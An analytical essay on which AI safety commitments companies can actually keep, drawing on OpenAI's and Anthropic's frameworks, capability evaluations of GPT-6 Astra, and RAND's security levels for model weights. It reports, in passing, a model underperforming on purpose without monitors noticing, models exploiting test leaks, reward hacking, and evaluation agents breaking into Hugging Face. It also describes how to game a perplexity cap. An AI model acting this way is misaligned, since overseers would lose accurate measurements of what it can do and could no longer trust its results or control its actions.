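# Telling achievable AI safety commitments from ones that cannot be met

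## What a safety commitment consists of and how it can be impossible to keep

An AI safety commitment is a public statement by a company or a state that it will take or avoid a specific action to limit the harm that powerful AI systems could cause. A company or state can make commitments that it lacks the power to keep. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made some of these, as well as some that it does have the power to keep.

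In September 2023, Anthropic committed to stricter safeguards for models that could help people of modest resources and expertise with chemical or biological weapons. It built filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers, and it put all the safeguards into effect in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) called the cost reasonable.

The same policy also planned for far more capable models and for protections strong enough to withstand attacks by states. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, conceding that the strongest measures might be impossible without collective action. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the top standard of protection against theft as "currently not possible".

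Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models of the day. A thief would want such a company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights has the model and can also undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, as the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains.

Safety commitments take several legal forms, the loosest of which is a pledge to a government. In July 2023, seven companies pledged to test their systems before release and to invest in protecting unreleased model weights, among other commitments listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

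A frontier safety framework is a company's own published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that had one. Companies write these policies before the dangers arrive, so regulators and the public can examine them in advance, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out.

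Laws can turn such a policy into a duty. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Proposed treaties would bind states. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts the scale of AI training. Verification is a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust each other.

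### The parts of a commitment

OpenAI's framework makes a commitment in the usual if-then form. If a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Like any commitment, this one has seven parts, though some are seldom stated: the party it binds, the trigger, the required action, the means and time available, the evidence of compliance, the consequence of failure, and the conditions under which it no longer applies.

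OpenAI's promise binds OpenAI, but other texts are less clear about who owes what. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, in the third version of the policy Anthropic promises to promote such recommendations but not to follow them on its own, though some were previously its own commitments. A recommendation to an industry binds nobody, because the industry has no common procedure for accepting one.

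The trigger is the condition that makes the promised action due. Some triggers are plain events. For example, the companies that promised the White House to test before release will know when a release is coming. OpenAI's trigger is a capability threshold, which is defined by what a model can do (the Carnegie Endowment's term is "tripwire"). To meet it, the model must give the novice more help than the tools available in 2021 could. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, which presumes that somebody can measure them.

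The required action may be a result or an effort. "Sufficiently minimise the risk" is a result, which a company can work hard for and still fail to achieve. The White House pledge to invest in cybersecurity is an effort that almost any solvent company can make, so outsiders learn little from it about how safe the weights will be. All twelve policies in METR's count include deployment safeguards, measures that lower the risk from a model in use, and eleven include security for the weights. Eight state conditions under which the company would halt development.

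The text of a promise rarely shows whether the party has the means and time to keep it. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest asking whether the necessary science exists or will exist by the time the commitment falls due, whether anyone else has done what was promised, and whether the company has enough money and people who know how to do it.

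Evidence of compliance is anything an outsider could inspect, such as an audit or the risk reports that Anthropic has promised to publish every three to six months. The consequences of a breach can include a penalty if the commitment is set by statute, but a company that breaks a voluntary framework mostly risks embarrassment.

A commitment's way out is often its least conspicuous part. An escape clause releases a party in stated circumstances, for instance when a competitor goes ahead without the same safeguards. All twelve policies also allow for updates, so a company can get out of a promise by revising it, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its promise to pause. A broad way out makes a commitment easier to keep by reducing what the company has promised.

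### Six obstacles

The most basic obstacle is that nobody knows how to do what was promised. According to RAND, nobody knows how to protect model weights against the most capable intelligence services. Such ignorance may be temporary. *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) gives the example of space flight, which the laws of physics always allowed but nobody in the early twentieth century could achieve. Anthropic previously treated strong security as an obligation that would apply once its models reached a given level, but now lists ambitious research into information security among its public goals.

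A company may also have the safeguard it promised but be unable to tell when the promise requires using it. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. The uncertainty would have been a much bigger problem if the safeguards had been ruinously expensive.

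Sometimes a commitment cannot be kept because another party does not cooperate. Anthropic wrote that it had recognised from the start that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to implement alone. It had hoped that governments would be ready to coordinate by then, but judged that they were not.

A commitment can also be impossible to keep in the time available. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, imagines a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. A fruit-pickers' union can bring in the harvest in time, but one equally skilled person working alone cannot. Anthropic met this problem when it supported an extensive laboratory trial to clarify the biological risk, because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

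A fifth obstacle is that a company may be unable to prove it has kept a commitment. Suppose it promises that no copy of its model's weights will ever leave its control, and it succeeds. It can show an inspector its security measures, but the inspector would see the same measures if someone had stolen a copy unnoticed.

The last obstacle is lack of will. The party could do what it promised, could perhaps even prove it, and chooses not to.

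### "Cannot" and "will not"

A company that lacks a technique or a willing partner would fail even if it did its best. A company that lacks only the will would succeed if it did its best. This is why lack of will needs separate treatment, and a forecast of whether the company will keep its word does not reveal it. Leaving aside promises kept by accident, the chance of success has two factors:

$$P(\text{kept}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{tries})$$

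Suppose one company has a 5% chance of trying to keep a safety commitment and a 90% chance of succeeding if it tries. Another is certain to try but has a 4.5% chance of succeeding. Both have a 4.5% chance of keeping the commitment. A fine or a newspaper campaign might well get the first company to keep it. The same pressure would do much less for the second, beyond making it keener to find a technique it does not have.

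Political philosophers have built their account of feasibility on the chance of success given trying. In 2012 Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, proposed that a state of affairs is feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about, and they turned this into a pair of tests. The binary test sorts actions into possible and impossible. An action passes only if it is compatible with every hard constraint, such as the laws of logic and of nature. The graded test (they call it "scalar") ranks outcomes by how probable they are if the agent tries, given soft constraints such as the economy, existing institutions and culture. Lawford-Smith writes the graded version as

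$$SF(O) = P(O \mid A_{\max})$$

where $O$ is the outcome and $A_{\max}$ is the available action most likely to produce it. Choosing the best action matters. The feasibility of breaking a window depends on what happens if someone throws a brick at it, and not on what happens if they stare at it.

Lawford-Smith thinks the graded test is more useful because the binary one rules out so little. For example, nothing in physics forbids a data centre that no spy can penetrate. A sensible definition for commitments is therefore graded: a commitment is feasible if the party it binds is likely enough to achieve it by trying, with the means and time it will have. How likely is "likely enough" depends on what is at stake. She allows that a very good outcome can be worth pursuing even when success is unlikely, which seems right for an aim but is a poor rule for a promise that others rely on. Alaga and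 colleagues warn that a developer may rely on a commitment to control a risk and then discover that it cannot carry the commitment out.

The phrase about future means also matters, since most AI commitments concern models that do not exist yet. Lawford-Smith gives the example of someone who speaks no Portuguese but can enrol in a class today and so can come to speak it later. Similarly, a company may reasonably promise a safeguard it has yet to invent, provided that it starts work and the work has a fair chance of finishing in time.

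We assume that the agent tries because otherwise its reluctance would become an excuse. Southwood observes in *The feasibility issue* that Australia is virtually certain not to invade Tuvalu, even though an invasion is perfectly feasible. Lawford-Smith counts other people's motives among the obstacles to what an agent can achieve, but not the agent's own motives. So a company that promises to stop its own training cannot use its rivals' continued training as an excuse, because their conduct makes stopping less attractive but no less possible. If the company had promised that no dangerous system would be built anywhere, its rivals' unwillingness to hold back would be a real obstacle.

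*Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* objects that assuming the agent tries hides whatever prevents agents from trying. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological phobia of jellyfish, and that someone is drowning among harmless ones. Phelps would easily save the person if he tried, but the phobia leaves no prospect of his trying. Philosophers disagree about whether the rescue is feasible.

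A corporate version would be a board of directors whose shareholders would dismiss it for proposing a halt. The shareholders' attitude is an external obstacle for the directors, but the company includes its shareholders, so for the company it is a lack of will. Since the company is normally the party that made the promise, "lack of will" is the right description, however helpless the directors may feel.

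The same test exposes a flaw in the rubric of Alaga and colleagues. The rubric rightly separates feasibility from compliance, but its feasibility criteria include whether the company allocates enough resources. Allocation is a decision, and a company that could pay for a security team but chooses not to has not reached any limit on what it can do.

### Ruinous cost

Halting a training run requires no new science, but the company could lose its lead and conceivably cease to exist, so a manager may sincerely say that the company cannot do it. Under one family of philosophical accounts, the manager would be right, because these accounts define the feasible as what an agent can achieve without undue sacrifice. Southwood rejects them, arguing that the two ideas must differ because it always makes sense to grant that something would require a terrible sacrifice and then ask whether it is infeasible.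 They also affect decisions differently, since an infeasible option is ruled out, but one that requires great sacrifice is still worth considering because the alternatives may require more.

Claims that something is impossible often leave out a condition. Southwood's example is a speaker who judges a carbon-neutral economy infeasible but has shown only that it is infeasible without higher petrol prices. "We cannot secure the weights" may likewise mean that the company cannot secure them while releasing models at its present pace. A company may also be able to keep each of its promises separately but not all of them together, a problem Hamlin discusses as co-feasibility.

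At the extreme, cost can make a commitment impossible to keep. Lawford-Smith treats the absolute limit of a budget, after all possible begging and borrowing, as a hard constraint for as long as it lasts. A safeguard that costs more than a company could ever raise is as unachievable as one that nobody has invented. How long a commitment lasts also matters. A company can stop a project once even if doing so bankrupts it, but a bankrupt company cannot go on guarding its model weights for ten years. Outsiders rarely see enough of a company's accounts to know whether it cannot afford a safeguard or just does not want to pay for it.

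### Declaratory policy

Diplomats have long experience with promises that others cannot check. They use the term "declaratory policy" for what governments say about when and why they might use nuclear weapons. RUSI's *Nuclear Narratives* treats these statements as central to deterring enemies and reassuring others. The best-known example is the no-first-use pledge, a promise to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. China and India are the only nuclear-armed states with a declared no-first-use policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Declaratory Policy and Negative Security Assurances*.

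Any nuclear state can keep a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, since keeping it takes only restraint. The Council on Foreign Relations' *‘No First Use’ and Nuclear Weapons* explains that the pledge leaves the weapons as they were and that no diplomatic arrangement can verify or enforce it. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev made this pledge in 1982. The Soviet Union could have kept it, but NATO's leaders never believed it would, and they had reason for doubt. A French diplomat later wrote that captured Warsaw Pact records showed operational plans for nuclear strikes in Germany at the outbreak of war, even if NATO used only conventional arms.

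China tried to make its own pledge believable by keeping missiles and warheads in separate units for decades, so that others could in principle detect preparations for a first strike. Some American and Indian strategists still doubt the pledge.

A declaratory commitment, by extension, is a promise that its maker cannot keep, or cannot show it is keeping, however sincere the promise is. A no-first-use pledge is declaratory only because its maker cannot prove that it is keeping it. A frontier developer acting alone today can neither keep its model weights safe from the best-equipped intelligence services nor prove that it has, so a promise to do so is declaratory on both grounds.

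## Triggers that nobody can measure reliably

Most frontier safety frameworks rest on if-then promises, which require a safeguard once a model reaches a stated capability. If a company cannot measure whether its model has reached that capability, it does not know whether the safeguard is required, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company has broken its promise.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because it sets out the procedure in detail and one of its triggers has since fired. It covers biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model is "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind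 of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and, for a Critical model, during development too.

### Quick tests and expert attacks

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release. For each test, it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask for slower work, such as red-teaming (experts try to get dangerous help out of the model) or laboratory studies with human participants. The committee makes a recommendation based on all the evidence, and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

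The biology results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how much judgement it takes to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists four tests for the High threshold, which concerns helping novices to create known biological threats. In these tests, the model answers questions about laboratory work without any novices taking part, and OpenAI compares its score with a level based on experts' performance.

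| Test | Warning level | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four as above the warning level. The tacit knowledge result depends on OpenAI's decision to count refusals as correct, since a model that declines to answer may well know the answer. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the score an upper bound. OpenAI also suspects that two of the three tests have become too easy to be informative. It treated Astra as High to be safe and added that laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

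A test separates dangerous models from harmless ones only if the harmless ones tend to fail it. Suppose 99% of dangerous models would pass. If 10% of harmless models also pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by about ten (0.99/0.10). If 90% of harmless models pass, it multiplies them by only 1.1. A fail would still be reassuring, but Anthropic found that the newest models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the results no longer give much evidence that a model is dangerous or that it is harmless.

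Even a low score may understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better prompts, better tools or further training may bring out abilities that the testers missed. A model could also score low deliberately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without the monitors noticing when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

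High scores can mislead as well. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that the model did better because it remembered published flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. In a biology test, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. A variable name included "single_true", and some earlier versions of the model inferred from it that only one would bind. OpenAI is retiring the biology test.

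Red-teaming gives firmer evidence, but mainly when it succeeds. If a model directed by an expert breaks into a well-defended system, it has the capability, but a failed attempt doesn't rule the capability out, because a better expert might succeed later. In biology even success is hard to interpret. When SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra on evading biosecurity screening, one response was the first ever to earn full marks. SecureBio's expert reviewers still doubted that the plan would be efficient or reliable in practice, and no responsible tester would carry it out to check.

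### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can test directly whether a model helps novices by giving it to some of them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. This comparison is close to the one in OpenAI's High threshold, which uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

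The participants attempted five tasks that used a harmless virus to model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to request. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the participants with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed all three.

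Other results were more favourable to the models. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But the models did poorly at DNA assembly, where they often produced wrong sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

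So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had little chance of detecting an effect on its main measure. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, they would have needed more than 400 people in each group for a 90% chance. The result is evidence against mid-2025 models having a very large effect on novices, but it doesn't rule out an effect that a security official would care about.

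The trial also didn't test whether participants could obtain a laboratory and materials, which the researchers supplied, or combine the steps into one project. Some participants made little use of the models. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The AI group received two newer models that came out during the trial, GPT-5 in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the last session. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, specialised biology systems made far fewer errors in sequence analysis, which had been one of the main weaknesses of the models in the trial. Such delays are hard to avoid because cells take days to grow, novices need many attempts, and someone has to analyse the results. Meanwhile, AI companies release new models every few months. A trial large enough to give a clear answer would probably take even longer.

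Anthropic calls this position the "zone of ambiguity". It had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and its own uncertainty weakened its case to outsiders. Anthropic still protected its own models, but the threshold did not work as a warning to others.

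### The Seoul pledge

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

Risk is harder to measure than capability. For biological attacks, the extra harm to expect from a model is roughly

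$$\Delta H = N\,(p_1 - p_0)\,D$$

where $N$ is the number of groups that attempt an attack, $p_1$ and $p_0$ are each group's chances of success with and without the model, and $D$ is the damage that a successful attack does. A trial like that of Hong and colleagues helps only with the difference between $p_1$ and $p_0$, and only for novices working on a harmless substitute. Estimating $N$ takes intelligence about people who hide their intentions, and $D$ could be a few deaths or millions. The pledge concerns the risk that remains after safeguards, so a company would also need to know how often determined attackers get past its filters. An error of a factor of ten in any of these quantities carries straight through to the answer.

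In practice, most companies with published policies have set capability thresholds and left the rest of the calculation to judgement. In December 2025, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published policies: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The policies of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none. On this count, at least eight of the twenty signatories had no published policy, and at least eleven had no published capability thresholds.

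Existing thresholds rely heavily on qualitative wording. Anthropic's, in the version METR quotes, was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use such weapons. Microsoft's refers to "meaningful uplift", and the company defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. Google DeepMind's is closest to the Seoul wording. It is based on additional expected harm "at severe scale", so the company still has to estimate every term in the formula. METR notes that xAI and Magic put more weight on numerical benchmarks. These are easier to check, but they have the same weakness as the other quick tests, because a high score on a set of questions doesn't show that a model could help someone carry out an attack.

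A company that signs the Seoul pledge in good faith can refrain from releasing a model, but it may be unable to tell whether the pledge requires it to withhold a particular one.

### The incentive not to declare a crossing

When the evidence is ambiguous, the company that decides whether a trigger has been met also bears the burden of acting on it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that securing the company's research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring alone took about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Under the framework, a Critical rating can also mean halting development.

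Let $p$ be the probability that a model is dangerous, $C$ the cost to the company of declaring that it has crossed the threshold, and $L$ the company's own loss if it releases a dangerous model without the extra safeguards. If those safeguards would prevent the loss, a company that considers only its own interests will declare a crossing when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If declaring costs the company $1 billion and the loss it risks by not declaring is $10 billion, it declares once $p$ passes 10%. If the rest of the world would lose another $90 billion, the best threshold for everyone together is 1%. Between 1% and 10%, the company benefits from waiting even though the public would be better off if it acted. The company can delay without lying by commissioning the slow study later, spending less effort on drawing out the model's full abilities, or concluding that an alarming test has become too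 easy. Each of these choices can also be legitimate, so the bias is hard to see from outside.

OpenAI's procedure offers limited protection. Under the framework, the company's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without it. The group decides when to request deeper testing of a model that may be near the Critical threshold. A board committee can review decisions, the board can reverse them, and employees can report suspected violations.

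Some pressures, though, encourage companies to declare a dangerous capability. A company that hides one risks lawsuits and the anger of its staff, and a rating that implies an unusually powerful model may attract customers. The formula also suggests that companies will be more willing to declare when the required safeguards are manageable, as Anthropic's were in 2025, than when the safeguard is a long halt.

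### A trigger that fired

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, a trigger with more demanding consequences. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

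Under the framework, OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version contains no such standard. Its worked examples of safeguards cover High models, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. The trigger was met before OpenAI had finished specifying the response, and the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

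OpenAI drew up stricter controls for Astra, including isolated testing environments, better protection of the model weights and monitoring of all of Astra's tool use, and paused only the internal work that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had committed before to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. On 18 August OpenAI reported that some Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements, but a significant number of workloads remained paused.

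OpenAI's most conspicuous stop was a two-week pause in some of its frontier training, including certain training for Astra. It came after AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the pause to that incident and not to the Critical rating. OpenAI held back for longer its larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It restarted the large frontier run on 28 August.

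OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, but limited the model's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. In OpenAI's favour, "cannot rule out" is weaker than "has reached", so the company began restricting work before a halt was strictly due, and it had safeguards by the time it confirmed the rating. A critic could answer that a company with good reason to suspect that a model was Critical should have stopped all development of it, including the runs that already met the new controls. The text does not settle this. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is adequate.

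The evidence for the rating was much better than anything available in biology. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in, but offered no further ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. An attack of this kind either works or fails, and testers can run it in a laboratory without hurting anybody. They would have to help a novice make a weapon to demonstrate the biological threshold as directly.

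OpenAI still had to judge whether its own demonstrations amounted to "many" hardened systems, and it chose the more cautious answer. The security company Irregular had tested Astra before release. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while its predecessor solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

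That choice counts against the view that companies will always find a reason not to declare. But the burden, though heavy, was limited, because OpenAI already had to tighten security after the Hugging Face break-in and could meet the new requirements in weeks. A rating that stopped a model for years would be a harder test of the same promise.

### Perplexity as a trigger

All these triggers require someone to judge what a model could do or help people do. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed one that a computer can calculate. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had called for industry-wide limits on AI development with perplexity as a shared measure. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which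 argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on the limits and need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Real models use tokens, which may be pieces of words.) If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, then over $n$ words

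$$\text{perplexity} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n\right)^{-1/n}$$

Suppose a model gives the words in a four-word passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a model that is always certain and always right. Because better models have lower perplexity, a cap on capability would have to be a minimum perplexity.

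Perplexity can be measured without a panel of virologists or an eight-week trial, as can the amount of computing used in training, which some treaty proposals would limit. Developers could calculate perplexity on the same text and compare the results. But it has no obvious connection to any particular danger. Nobody knows at what perplexity a model becomes able to help a novice make a weapon, so the difficult judgement would be where to set the limit rather than how to measure the model.

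Companies could also game a perplexity limit. Suppose the rules forbid a perplexity below 3 and a company's model scores 2. The company could add a final step that halves the probability of the model's first choice and spreads the difference thinly over thousands of other words. If the model had given the right word a probability of 1/2, it would now give it 1/4, and its perplexity would rise to 4. It would still rank the same words highest and would be just as capable. An inspector with full access might catch such a crude trick, but a company could also omit the kind of text used in the test from the training data.

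Reinforcement learning would be harder to deal with by inspection. It rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make the model much better at finding software flaws, for example, without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company at the perplexity limit would therefore have good reason to put its effort into reinforcement learning. This training also has its own risk, which OpenAI describes as models finding ways to earn high rewards without doing what their developers intended. The large run that OpenAI held back in August used reinforcement learning, and a perplexity limit would have done little to restrain it.

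## Safeguards that no one yet knows how to deliver

A company must deliver a promised safeguard once its trigger is met, but some companies have promised safeguards that did not yet exist. No one has yet built full protection for model weights against the most capable states, or knows how to show with high confidence that a very capable model is safe. Computer scientists have proved that, under plausible assumptions, an unremovable mark on AI-generated content cannot exist.

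### Five levels of protection against theft

RAND (2024) set out five security levels for model weights after interviewing 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at frontier developers. It defined each level by the attackers that level should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of its requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs |
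| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encryption whenever they move |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
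| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight independent layers |

By definition, a system at any of the first four levels can "likely thwart" its attackers, but a level 5 system only "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

One difficulty is the number of ways in. RAND lists 38 methods of attack, ranging from unpatched software to wiretaps, bribery and armed break-ins, and warns that strength against one does not make up for weakness against another. If each method independently gives an attacker a chance $q$ of success, the chance that at least one works is

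$$P(\text{theft}) = 1 - (1 - q)^{38}$$

A company that blocked each of the 38 methods 99% of the time would still lose its weights about 32% of the time to an attacker who tried them all. To cut that risk to 1%, it would have to limit each method to about one success in 3,800 attempts. The company's real odds are better, because many of the methods complete only one step of a theft, but an intelligence service can also keep trying for years.

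RAND called level 5 "currently not possible" partly because companies sell access to their models over the internet. It believed that off-the-shelf products and ordinary industry practice could not keep a determined, capable state out of a connected system. It recommended developing tamper-resistant devices that would hold the weights and allow only a few specialised operations on them. It also expected that companies would need help from national security agencies and that some of the work would take years.

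RAND left out any measure that needed new research or whose feasibility was unknown, so "not possible" meant that the engineering had not been done. That obstacle is less permanent than a gap in scientific knowledge.

Some experts thought the level 3 measures were already enough against every attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder the most capable states' top-priority operations. If the pessimists are right, a company could carry out every measure at level 5 and still have its weights stolen. It could then keep a promise to install the measures, but not a promise to prevent theft.

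### Work on level 5 since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security engineers from frontier developers, data centre companies and government, began work in March 2025. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted its first requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assuming an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to spend and a budget of up to $1 billion.

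Their design puts the weights in enclaves, sealed-off parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. The design also physically limits how fast data can leave. Because frontier models are so large, this gives defenders far longer to notice a theft. A thief could copy out two terabytes of weights in about six hours at 100 megabytes per second, but would need 23 days at one megabyte per second.

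The same limit hinders training runs spread over several sites, because developers have to repeatedly exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself. Under the draft, they would have to carry large transfers on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training across sites infeasible. One idea, which they call speculative, is to do reinforcement learning at separate sites and exchange drives once a day.

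A company cannot close some of the other gaps alone. Chip makers would have to add security features that take years to develop, and they do not claim that their current products can withstand physical attack. A company's own background checks may not catch an agent whom a foreign state has placed on its staff, so Thiergart and colleagues ask whether government vetting will be necessary. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the federal government should treat these companies' security as a national responsibility rather than leave it to them as a business decision. Sabotage is the hardest problem to solve. Nobody can reliably detect material that a skilled attacker has planted in training data to corrupt a model, and according to the draft, a full defence depends on research breakthroughs.

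The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach security level 5 within six months of deciding to do so. That may be too late, because its draft standard is mainly for companies close to fully automating AI research, and OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the same group, similarly forecasts that on the default path, companies will probably automate AI research before any of them reaches level 5.

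RAND has since become more optimistic about data centres that only run models that have already finished training. According to its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a company could build such a centre to level 5 today with proven technology. The design includes data diodes, which let data through in one direction only. The centre would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on who could enter, so RAND recommends it for uses such as national security and emergency response. RAND was still urging others to start on detailed designs and prototypes, so the claim rests on engineering judgement.

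Even so, it changes what a company can reasonably promise. Within a few years, it looks feasible for a company to promise that it will run its most dangerous model only inside a level 5 centre. It does not look feasible in that time to promise that no state will steal its best models if it goes on training and selling them as it does now.

Even if a developer protected its model's weights, a rival could still steal the methods behind them and, with enough computing power, train a similar model. Methods are harder to guard than weights because, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, they are scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation.

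### What Anthropic could deliver in 2025

The safeguards that Anthropic put into effect in May 2025 had a more modest aim. They are called ASL-3, after the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which are separate from RAND's scale. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the model to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and the weights to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. Anthropic believed it could achieve both with enough investment and advance planning.

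The filters against misuse are separate language models that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. To build them, Anthropic described which uses were prohibited, borderline or clearly acceptable. It then generated examples of each and trained the filters on them.

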